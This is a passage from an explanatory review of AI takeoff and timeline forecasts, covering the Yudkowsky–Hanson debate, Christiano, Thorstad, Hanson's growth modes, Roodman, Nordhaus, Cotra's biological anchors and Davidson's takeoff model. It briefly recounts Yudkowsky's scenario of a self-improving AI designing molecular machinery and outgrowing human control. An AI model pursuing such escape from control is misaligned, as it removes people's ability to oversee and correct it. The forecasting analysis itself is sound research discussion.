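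Keeping up the pace also took more and more engineers. Thorstad cites an economic study finding that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. With a doubling every two years, that is about 21 doublings, each of which took roughly 14% more research than the one before. This increase is small compared with what AI researchers could gain by running on the chips they design, though Thorstad presents it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The speed-up argument holds as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, so slow factories are a much more serious obstacle than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

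### One project or the whole economy?

Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, thought such arguments relied on too many untested ideas. He preferred what psychologists call the outside view. People asked when they will finish their Christmas shopping usually guess too early, and do better if they recall when they finished last year. Hanson applied this approach to the singularity by comparing AI with past jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky answered that people who take the outside view can't agree on what to compare AI with. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, while someone in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true.

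They also disagreed about where the improvement would happen. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson expects no single AI to contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, just as no single firm does now. Each AI would improve mainly by using what thousands of others had discovered. Growth might become very fast, but the whole economy would speed up together.

Yudkowsky tested this idea by asking why the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could import knowledge that others had already paid to produce. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements couldn't cross between species. The disagreement therefore depends on whether improvements to one AI spread to others, as knowledge spreads between countries,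 or stay with it, as genes stay within a species.

They would stay within one project if a few secretive projects used designs too different to exchange parts, and one of them found a basic improvement that the others lacked. If growth then became fast enough, a one-week lead could be decisive. They would spread if many firms had similar systems and could earn more by selling an improvement than by hiding it. A novelist, for example, earns more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping the only copy.

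Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's model included only the number of human-like minds and ignored the possibility of faster, larger or better-designed ones. He pointed out that no number of chimpanzees can replace a human scientist. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean treating it as negligible. That's fair, but he gave no reason in that reply to think his conclusion would hold if the omitted factors were included.

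Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff differs in that he accepts the feedback loop. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which companies will have strong reasons to use. The world will therefore already be changing fast when the better system appears. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. AISafety.info describes the result as hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, as in the speed-up argument, though people would see it coming and no project would start it alone.

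His argument is weaker if the slightly worse system is nearly useless. A pile of uranium just below the critical size, for example, can't sustain a chain reaction, even though it is almost identical to a pile that can. His argument therefore depends largely on whether imperfect AI researchers are worth paying for, and the commercial success of imperfect AI programmers suggests that they are.

### Do the returns last?

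Thorstad grants that AI may reach roughly human level, but disputes the assumption that it would then quickly improve by several orders of magnitude. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, since fast growth often ends. In 1960 a well-known model of world population, fitted to the growth up to then, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, but growth slowed.

Thorstad expects ideas for improving AI to become harder to find, like fish in a pond after the easiest have been caught. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that replacing the researchers with machines doesn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problem. However, research effort would rise along with the difficulty, and the outcome depends on which rises faster. Thorstad acknowledges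 that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. These models can still produce an explosion because each discovery adds to the effort that goes into the next. The drug figures can't show whether this would happen in AI, because new drugs don't make pharmaceutical researchers more productive the way better AI would improve machine researchers.

Bottlenecks are a harder problem. As with chip fabrication, any step that nobody can speed up limits the whole process, and Thorstad thinks that self-improvement has many such steps, including mining, construction and power generation. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that an intelligent system, unlike a heap of uranium, will look for ways around an obstacle. That may work for a shortage of chips if software can do more with the existing ones. The argument is less convincing for experiments that take a long time to run. The larger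 the predicted improvement, the more of these steps have to be sped up or avoided.

Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The smallest parts of the best transistors are only about ten atoms wide, so they can't shrink much further. But the brain is nowhere near physical limits. Yudkowsky notes that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and that each operation in the brain gives off about a million times more heat than the physical minimum. Physical limits will stop the growth somewhere, but there's little reason to think they would stop it near the human level.

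Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting. This objection works well against the hardware-alone claim but less well against Good's, which relies on better designs. Better software has greatly improved chess programs and language models, and an AI that was good at making such improvements could keep improving on the same computers.

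Thorstad is right that nobody had shown that the returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. But his evidence is mostly about other fields and the effects of hardware, so it casts doubt on an explosion more than it rules one out. Later researchers tried to measure the returns in AI software directly.

### What the record of language models can show

Language models have improved quickly since 2020, and somewhat faster since 2024, but no model has suddenly jumped far ahead of the rest. Several companies have stayed close to the front, and others have followed using far less compute. This fits Hanson's view that improvements spread and Christiano's view that useful systems arrive before powerful ones. It counts against the idea that one small team would find a basic insight and leave everyone else behind from a low starting point.

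One milestone in Yudkowsky's scenario has already been reached without a takeoff. He imagined that a self-improving AI would learn to predict protein structures, use that knowledge to design its own molecular machinery, and soon outgrow human control. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. It was a specialised program that people had designed, and it couldn't improve itself or do much else. Yudkowsky's scenario needed more than structure prediction, but he was wrong to treat solving that problem as a sign of general power.

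The steady record is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI systems do most of the research. For most of these years, people designed the methods and AI contributed little, so the feedback loop that Good described barely operated. Suppose that each unit of human research leads to AI systems that do k further units, which lead to k² more, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

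This comes to 2 units when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Progress in this model is smooth while k is small and becomes very steep as k approaches 1. The neutron count in Fermi's pile also levelled off each time his team pulled the control rod out a little further, until the last pull. A forecaster who looked only at the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again. Fermi knew it would keep rising because he had calculated k, but nobody has comparable equations for AI.

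In this model, if k rises gradually, AI systems will contribute visibly more to research well before they can sustain progress without people. That would give some warning of an explosion, though perhaps only a little if k rises from 0.9 to above 1 within a single generation of AI systems.

Yudkowsky now relies less on self-improvement than he did in 2013. According to AISafety.info, he thinks people's ordinary improvements to AI may cause big enough leaps in capability before self-improvement becomes important. This extends his earlier suggestion that a takeoff might begin with someone with money applying an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms that "don't entirely fail to scale".

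That possibility gives computing power a larger role than it has in Good's argument, though the extra power would come from a bigger budget rather than cheaper chips. The leap also needs a different explanation, because a system that people improve from outside has no feedback loop. The evolution of human brains might offer one, if a modest change in design can suddenly make a mind far more capable. So far, enormous increases in the computing power used for language models have not produced a leap of that size.

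## Hanson: the next jump in economic growth

Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about self-improving AI, based his own forecast on economic history. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as three periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. Hanson then asked what a fourth period would look like if it resembled the others.

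Most of the data came from the economic historian Bradford DeLong, who had estimated world output back to 1 million BC, mainly from population figures. Hanson replaced the figures for the earliest periods with newer estimates, which gave him 54 data points going back to 2 million BC.

Hanson thought that some part of the economy is usually growing much faster than the rest but nearly always slows down once the size of the whole economy limits it. Very rarely, a fast-growing part changes the economy so much that the rest speeds up to match. Farming populations, for example, grew exponentially for several thousand years before they made up most of humanity.

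### From old doubling times to the next one

In Hanson's preferred model, each mode of growth has its own exponential term. An older term x and a newer term y combine as

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the terms simply add together. The switch to the faster mode is more abrupt when a is larger and very gradual when a is near zero. The best fit gave 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two modes that competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which worked alongside farming.

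| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold | more than 9.2 |

The first row describes the largest animal brains, which Hanson added for comparison. If the next speed-up matches one of these three, the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, shrinks to

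329 ÷ 246 = 1.3 weeks

329 ÷ 152 = 2.2 weeks

329 ÷ 144 = 2.3 weeks

World output was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explained the difference by saying that the change to industry was still under way and that the industrial term would not overtake the older ones until 2020.

Hanson used rounder numbers in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). Output doubled every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 under farming and every 15 under industry, so he put the speed-ups at about 250-fold and 60-fold. He concluded that the economy would soon double in "a week to a month", but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. His range fits the older figure of 6.3 years better, which gives about nine days and five and a half weeks.

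Hanson's date for the next transition is much vaguer. He counted nine doublings of output under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so the transition would be overdue if industry lasted for only as many doublings as hunting or farming. He expected it by around 2075 if industry instead lasted for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did.

The change would be quick once it started. In an illustration from the 2000 paper, the new mode raises the growth rate by only 6% in the first year anyone could notice it, for example from 4.7% to 5.0%. Within six years, the economy then grows by a larger factor than it had since 2 million BC.

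### Why the cause should be machines

Kurzweil extended a smooth curve of computing per dollar, so he could forecast from the recent trend. In Hanson's account, growth stays steady for a long time and then jumps, so recent growth is little help in predicting when the next jump will come. Hanson's arithmetic also doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power or any figures for computers.

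Hanson brings in computers only to explain what could cause such a jump. He rules out improvements to any single sector, because sectors such as farming, energy and transport each make up a small part of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly cut the cost of equipment for manufacturing, which was less than 10% of US output. But wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. An innovation that could replace human labour would therefore affect almost everything, and machines with human-level intelligence are the obvious candidate.

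Like Moravec, Hanson pictured machines as water rising over a landscape of human tasks, but his landscape included a wide plateau. He expected the first human-level machines to be simulations of scanned human brains. These would be about as good as people at most tasks, so a small fall in their price would let them replace workers in a huge number of jobs at once. Such a plateau is less likely with language models, because they are far better at some tasks than at others.

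He gave three reasons why growth would then speed up:

- Factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children.
- The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing.
- A growing economy would use more computers and spend more on improving them, so computers would get better faster than before.

Under the second reason, falling hardware costs have a large effect, but only once machines can replace workers. Hanson noted that the computing power a given amount of money buys had doubled every couple of years, while people using word processors and spreadsheets noticed only small improvements. This counts against the claim that better hardware alone is enough to bring about a singularity.

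The mechanism also doesn't yield the forecast doubling time of two weeks, which comes only from the ratios between past doubling times. When Hanson wrote the 2000 paper, computer hardware doubled every one to two years, and he cited formal models in which an economy run by machines doubles in "a year or so, or even much less". An economy that doubled every two weeks would also have to double its power stations, mines and chip factories at that rate, unless it found ways to produce more with the ones it had.

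### Two transitions and rough data

The most obvious objection is that the world economy has made only two such transitions. The third ratio compares brain size with economic output, and Hanson acknowledged that the two aren't directly comparable.

The projection also depends on how the terms combine. When Hanson added four exponential terms, the average error was 1.8%, almost the same as the 1.7% of his preferred model. But this version splits the change to industry into two smaller steps and puts the next doubling time between 18 days and four years. His published estimates also changed. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, the abstract of his revised paper referred to a doubling time measured in days, although it said that history only "weakly suggests" this.

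Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. Output grew 37-fold in that time. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the change to industry 40 years too late.

The preferred model has also predicted growth poorly since 2000. Its equations put the 2020 growth rate halfway between the farming and industrial rates, which means a doubling time of about 12.5 years. The model therefore implies that output grew about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). If the industrial doubling time is really 15 years or more, the projected next doubling time becomes at least two to three times longer, though still weeks or months.

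The ancient data are another weakness. In his course notes *WEEK 2*, DeLong (2026) calls his figures for the longest run of history "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". Roodman found a probable mistake in one of the estimates Hanson substituted, a population of half a million between 1 million and 500,000 BC. The original calculation assumed 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives 9.7 million people.

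That matters because half a million is close to what steady growth from 10,000 people in 2 million BC would have produced. A population of 9.7 million would have had to shrink to reach the 4 million estimated for 10,000 BC. The doubling time may still be about right. The older figures that Hanson rejected rise from 125,000 people in 1 million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, or five doublings of about 198,000 years each. But these figures can't establish that growth was steady, and the argument for separate modes depends on steady growth.

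### One accelerating curve instead of three modes

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted world output since 10,000 BC with a single curve. Leaving out random shocks and a small term for depreciation, it is

dy/dt = sy^(1+B)

where y is world output and s and B are constants. The growth rate is syᴮ, so it rises as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimated B at 0.55. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the next doubling takes only about two thirds as long. As in the speed-up argument, output therefore becomes infinite at a finite date. The median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and other choices of data move the median to between 2041 and 2060.

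Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) explains the acceleration with an example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. If investment doubles the first three, output doubles, and if technology doubles as well, output quadruples. The next generation can invest four times as much, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. Technology causes the acceleration because everyone can use the same idea at once.

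Hanson had also tried this kind of curve. His best fit became infinite in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, much larger than that of his sequence of modes. Roodman's version allows for random shocks and fits better. Most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as "gentle ripples" on his graph.

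But when Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each observation, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions. He took this as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which supports Hanson. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. This is a bigger problem for Roodman's curve than for Hanson's modes, because on the curve, growth should already be accelerating. On a path that reaches infinity in 2047, output would double between 2019 and about 2028, growing by 8% a year, but actual growth has stayed around 3%.

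A later Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth offers an explanation for the slowdown. For most of history, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and more output. In the late nineteenth century, birth rates began to fall as countries got richer, which broke that loop. If machines could do the work of people, more output could again produce more workers. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, though he treats the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output shot up and then collapsed.

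The two approaches are more similar than they seem. Roodman points out that if Hanson's jumps kept coming, they would also lead to a singularity, because each growth mode would be much shorter than the last. But Hanson thought physical limits would probably stop growth within a few decades of the next jump.

A third reading of the past gives less reason to expect an explosion. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. An index that gains one point a year grows by 1% when it stands at 100 but by 0.5% at 200. The yearly gains increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so this account also has jumps, but growth between them is linear. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries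 and periods. Productivity is only one part of total output, so these results don't directly contradict Hanson's fit, but they cast doubt on the assumption that growth within a mode is naturally exponential.

### Can cheap computing speed up the whole economy?

The Yale economist William Nordhaus examined a more gradual route to a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which first circulated in 2015. He starts from the fall in computing costs that Moravec and Kurzweil relied on and asks whether it could make the whole economy accelerate.

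An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. If computing accounts for 2% of income and grows by 40% a year, it adds only 0.8 percentage points to economic growth. Cheaper computing can produce explosive growth only if its share of income rises as its price falls.

Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, a fall in the price of computing leads people to buy so much more that its share of income rises. If it is below 1, the share falls, and the economy becomes limited by whatever computers can't replace. In a simple model with fixed labour, where computing and labour start with equal shares, output grows as follows:

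| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1,000 times the computing | Output with 1,000,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 1 | 32× | 1,000× |
| 1.25 | 96× | about 42,000× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never more than double, however cheap computers become. Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, in which labour stayed constant and technology made capital 10% more effective each year. Economic growth accelerated even though the pace of innovation stayed the same, because capital's share of income kept rising. But Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post summarising the paper, that the best estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital are below 1.

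Nordhaus derived six signs that an economy approaching such a singularity should show. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* lists them with his results:

| Expected sign | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising by about 0.5% a year, which would take roughly a century |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, its cost was falling fairly slowly |
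| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take more than a century |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Four of the six signs were evidence against an approaching singularity. The other two suggested that growth would take a century or more to exceed 20% a year, so Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

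This is good evidence that decades of cheaper computers had not caused explosive economic growth, and it counts against forecasts in which growth rises gradually as computing costs fall. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's jump. In his illustration, the new mode has almost no effect on growth until a few years before it takes over, so all six tests could fail shortly before the jump. The elasticity could also change, because past estimates are based on machines that did some tasks and left the rest to people, whereas a machine that could do every job would be a near-perfect substitute for labour.

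## Biological anchors and compute-based takeoff models

Forecasts from economic history leave open when anyone could build a machine that does every job. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that date by starting, as Moravec had, from the computing power of the brain. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning a model that, once many copies of it were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

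Moravec asked when $1,000 would buy enough computing power to run a mind, while Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train one. Cotra's question therefore involves the cost of training, rising budgets and better software, which Moravec's curve left out.

### From one brain to a training run

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains Cotra's method. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so she asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The answer depends on what counts as training, so she made six estimates, called biological anchors.

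The lowest estimate covers one person's learning from birth to age 32, or about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra started from a much higher figure, about 10²⁷, and settled on 10²⁸. She reasoned that engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. A low requirement would also have meant that developers had a good chance of building transformative AI with computers they had already used.

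The highest estimate counts the computation done by all nervous systems since neurons first evolved. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. This gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP, ten trillion times the lifetime figure.

Three of the other anchors combine the brain's speed with what researchers know about training neural networks. They use an unusual unit, the subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model that is three or four words. They also depend on the "effective horizon length", or how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word gives an answer almost at once, while a change that affects long-term planning might take months to show up. The calculation is

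training compute = FLOP per subjective second × training samples × horizon length

Cotra's medium horizon runs from 1,000 to a million subjective seconds, with a midpoint of about nine hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds. With central figures of roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 10¹³ samples, the requirement is

10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × 3 × 10⁴ = 3 × 10³³ FLOP

Her full calculation used ranges in place of single numbers and came out ten times higher.

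The genome anchor also starts from the brain's speed, but it assumes the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. It uses a long horizon because feedback on a genome comes very slowly in evolution.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
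| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of them far too low | | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements. She considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty, since it could range from one second to a billion seconds.

### When a developer can afford it

Cotra then estimated when a developer could pay for that much compute. She assumed that:

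- the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen roughly a millionfold;
- after a rapid rise up to 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy;
- better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

The result was an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She later wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that these numbers had also been roughly her overall view.

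A simplified run shows how little of this depends on hardware alone. Take the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and start from 5 × 10²⁶, about the size of the largest known training run in 2025. The gap is 60-million-fold, or 25.8 doublings. Cotra's assumptions give 0.4 doublings a year from cheaper chips, 0.5 from spending and about 0.4 from algorithms. Five years of better algorithms since 2020 would already have closed two doublings, which leaves

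23.8 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 18.3 years

and a date of 2043. With the methods of 2020 and a budget fixed at its 2025 level, cheaper chips would need 65 years to close the whole gap. Under Cotra's assumptions they would never close it, because she expected price falls to level off after a millionfold gain. Only the lifetime anchor gives hardware alone a good chance in the near future. Its requirement is 20 times the 2025 training run, a gap that cheaper chips would close in about 11 years.

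So Cotra's forecast doesn't support the hardware-alone claim. It does resemble the hardware-pacing claim, though it also takes budgets into account, because it assumes that the methods of 2020 would produce transformative AI if someone trained a large enough model. Epoch AI lists some reasons to believe this, including scaling laws and the many neural-network designs that people proposed decades before they had the compute to make them competitive.

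### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He wrote it as an imaginary argument with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy, and accused all of them of the same mistake.

The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their operations per second seems reasonable only because people know so little about how brains compute.

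Yudkowsky thought the arrival date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the first. Later forecasters thought they had fixed his error by choosing a better biological quantity. Around 2006, someone on the internet added up all the computation in evolution and got about 10⁴³ operations. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a brain-sized network. In Yudkowsky's view, each estimate assumed that people would build AI in the way that seemed natural when the forecaster was writing.

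Moravec, for example, could not have known in 1988 that developers would spend far more computation on training a program than on running it. Neural networks with more than a few layers didn't work then. Even in 2007, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 models, because nobody had a standard way to get better results from a single, much larger one. Yudkowsky expected more such changes before 2050.

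Yudkowsky's most testable objection was to the rate of algorithmic progress. If better methods halve the compute needed every two to three years, researchers using only pre-2017 techniques should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice the compute. Researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times as much. He found both implausible. Gundlach and colleagues' later comparison of LSTMs with Transformers supports him on language models, since it found that Transformers had far more than a twofold advantage.

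The comparison with watts is less convincing. Scaling laws show that neural networks improve predictably with more training compute, and nobody has found a similar relationship between a computer's power use and its abilities. It therefore makes sense to ask how much compute a given ability needs. But scaling laws don't show that the answer has anything to do with brains, so the objection still applies to the anchors.

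### An upper bound or a forecast?

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make. Cotra had not claimed that developers would in fact build transformative AI by scaling up the methods of 2020. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky acknowledged most of the specific weaknesses critics had identified but still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

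Cotra's estimate is meant as a soft upper bound. Training one enormous model is an unusually crude way to build AI, so if it would work by a certain year, someone will probably have found a cheaper way by then. For this reason, Cotra thought her model underestimated the probability of AI arriving by later dates. She thought it overestimated the probability for early dates, since regulation or other obstacles could delay a project that was already affordable.

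Yudkowsky anticipated this defence in his essay and admitted "some justice" in it. He had argued that the estimate was both almost uninformative and predictably too high, but an estimate that is predictably too high is informative. He therefore separated the two claims. He considered the biological calculation nearly worthless as evidence about dates, and he expected AI sooner than 2050 on other grounds.

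The upper bound also holds only if the crude method works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Nobody has trained a model that large, but language models have kept improving with scale well past GPT-3, so the evidence so far favours Cotra on this point.

One reader who commented on *Draft report on AI timelines* defended it as a framework that assumes almost nothing. Someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can raise the compute requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. That makes the model useful for showing where two people disagree. It also means that the forecast depends heavily on who chooses the inputs, and Yudkowsky was suspicious that those inputs had produced a date exactly thirty years away. The writer Charles Platt had joked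 decades earlier that forecasters always expect strong AI in thirty years.

### Which inputs were wrong

Two years later, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, surprisingly fast progress, and a better chance that training with short horizons would be enough. In a later online comment, she put the median at around 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone. Her original model had given only about a 10% chance of affordable transformative AI by then.

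*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the late date mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but recent estimates put the improvement at about 200%, or 3-fold. Cotra had warned readers that, of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

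Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers could directly optimise for that narrow benchmark, and because transformative AI might need progress on several separate problems at once. This adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction, because AlexNet's performance was an easy target, and software progress looks slower when measured on easy targets.

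To show how much each input matters in the simplified run, the table replaces Cotra's growth rates with those observed for language models: 1.49-fold a year for price-performance, 3.5-fold for spending and about 3-fold for algorithms.

| Inputs changed to observed rates | Doublings a year | Medium-horizon requirement affordable in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 2043 |
| Price-performance | 1.48 | 2041 |
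| Spending | 2.61 | 2034 |
| Algorithms | 2.48 | 2032 |
| All three | 3.97 | 2029 or 2030 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress makes the date 11 years earlier, partly because the faster rate also applies to the years from 2020 to 2025. If Cotra had kept the 16-month halving time, the date would have been about 2038. Chips also improved faster than she expected, but correcting for that moves the date by only two years.

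Spending matters almost as much as algorithms in this calculation, although Astral Codex Ten considers Cotra's spending forecast fairly close. These claims can both be true because she expected spending to rise rapidly before 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so her forecast fails only if budgets keep growing 3.5-fold a year. The 3-fold figure for algorithms is also uncertain, and if it is too high, it makes her error look bigger than it was.

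A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that Cotra's 2022 revisions did not include a simple increase in algorithmic progress. Most of them lowered the compute requirement instead. With the short-horizon requirement of 10³² FLOP and all her original growth rates, the simplified run gives 2037, six years earlier than with the medium horizon. So the original date had at least two independent sources of error, and fixing either one would have made it earlier.

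It is harder to judge whether the anchors themselves were accurate. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. It also argues that the horizon of seconds is already ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and are still not transformative. But Cotra's horizon measures how long it takes to get feedback during training, which can be much shorter than the tasks a model later performs. Language models trained mostly to predict the next token have learned to do such long tasks, which is some evidence for short horizons, although the later training that rewards correct solutions uses longer ones.

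Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late and that the model depended on a poorly known rate of software progress. He also expected a new approach to make the accounting useless, but so far this has been wrong, since nothing has replaced deep learning and effective compute is still a workable way to describe progress.

### Davidson: from a date to a takeoff

Cotra's model ends when transformative AI becomes affordable. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, examined how fast AI would improve just before and after that point. He included the work that less capable systems do before transformative AI arrives, which also brings its arrival date forward.

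Davidson measured progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can "readily" automate, weighted by what people earned for doing them in 2020. A task counts if automating it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. He defined takeoff as the period in which that share rises from 20% to 100%. The abstract of his report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gives his best guess that training AI to do all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them. The model's median estimate for the length of takeoff is three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* adds that he expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

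The speed comes from a feedback loop. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, including tasks in chip design and AI research. That work makes computing cheaper and algorithms better, which raises effective compute again. Investment also jumps once companies and governments realise how much advanced AI would be worth.

In the simplest version, AI does a share f of research tasks at almost no cost, and people move to the remaining tasks, each of which then gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people. Research runs 1.25 times as fast when AI does 20% of the tasks, twice as fast at 50%, five times at 80% and twenty times at 95%, so most of the speedup comes near the end of the transition.

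Davidson estimated average growth during the takeoff and compared it with the previous decade. The table gives his figures in factors of ten per year and divides the 10,000-fold gap, which is four factors of ten, by the total:

| Run | Spending | Cheaper chips | Better algorithms | Total | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only, pace of the previous decade | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 40 |
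| Chips only, with AI helping to design them | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 20 |
| All three, pace of the previous decade | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4 |
| All three, with AI help | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Hardware progress alone would take two decades to close the gap in effective compute, even if automation doubled its rate. At Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 49% a year, it would take 23 years without help from automation. In the run with all three inputs, better algorithms supply over 60% of the growth and cheaper chips about 15%. The feedback loop has a limited effect on the average, since the gap would take only four years to close without it. A takeoff of a few years follows mostly from assuming that effective compute already grows about tenfold a year and that the gap is only 10,000-fold.

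### What the takeoff length depends on

The size of the gap is the most important input and one of the least certain. Davidson combined seven kinds of evidence to estimate it, including how AI performance changes with model size in different fields and how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. None directly measures how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first.

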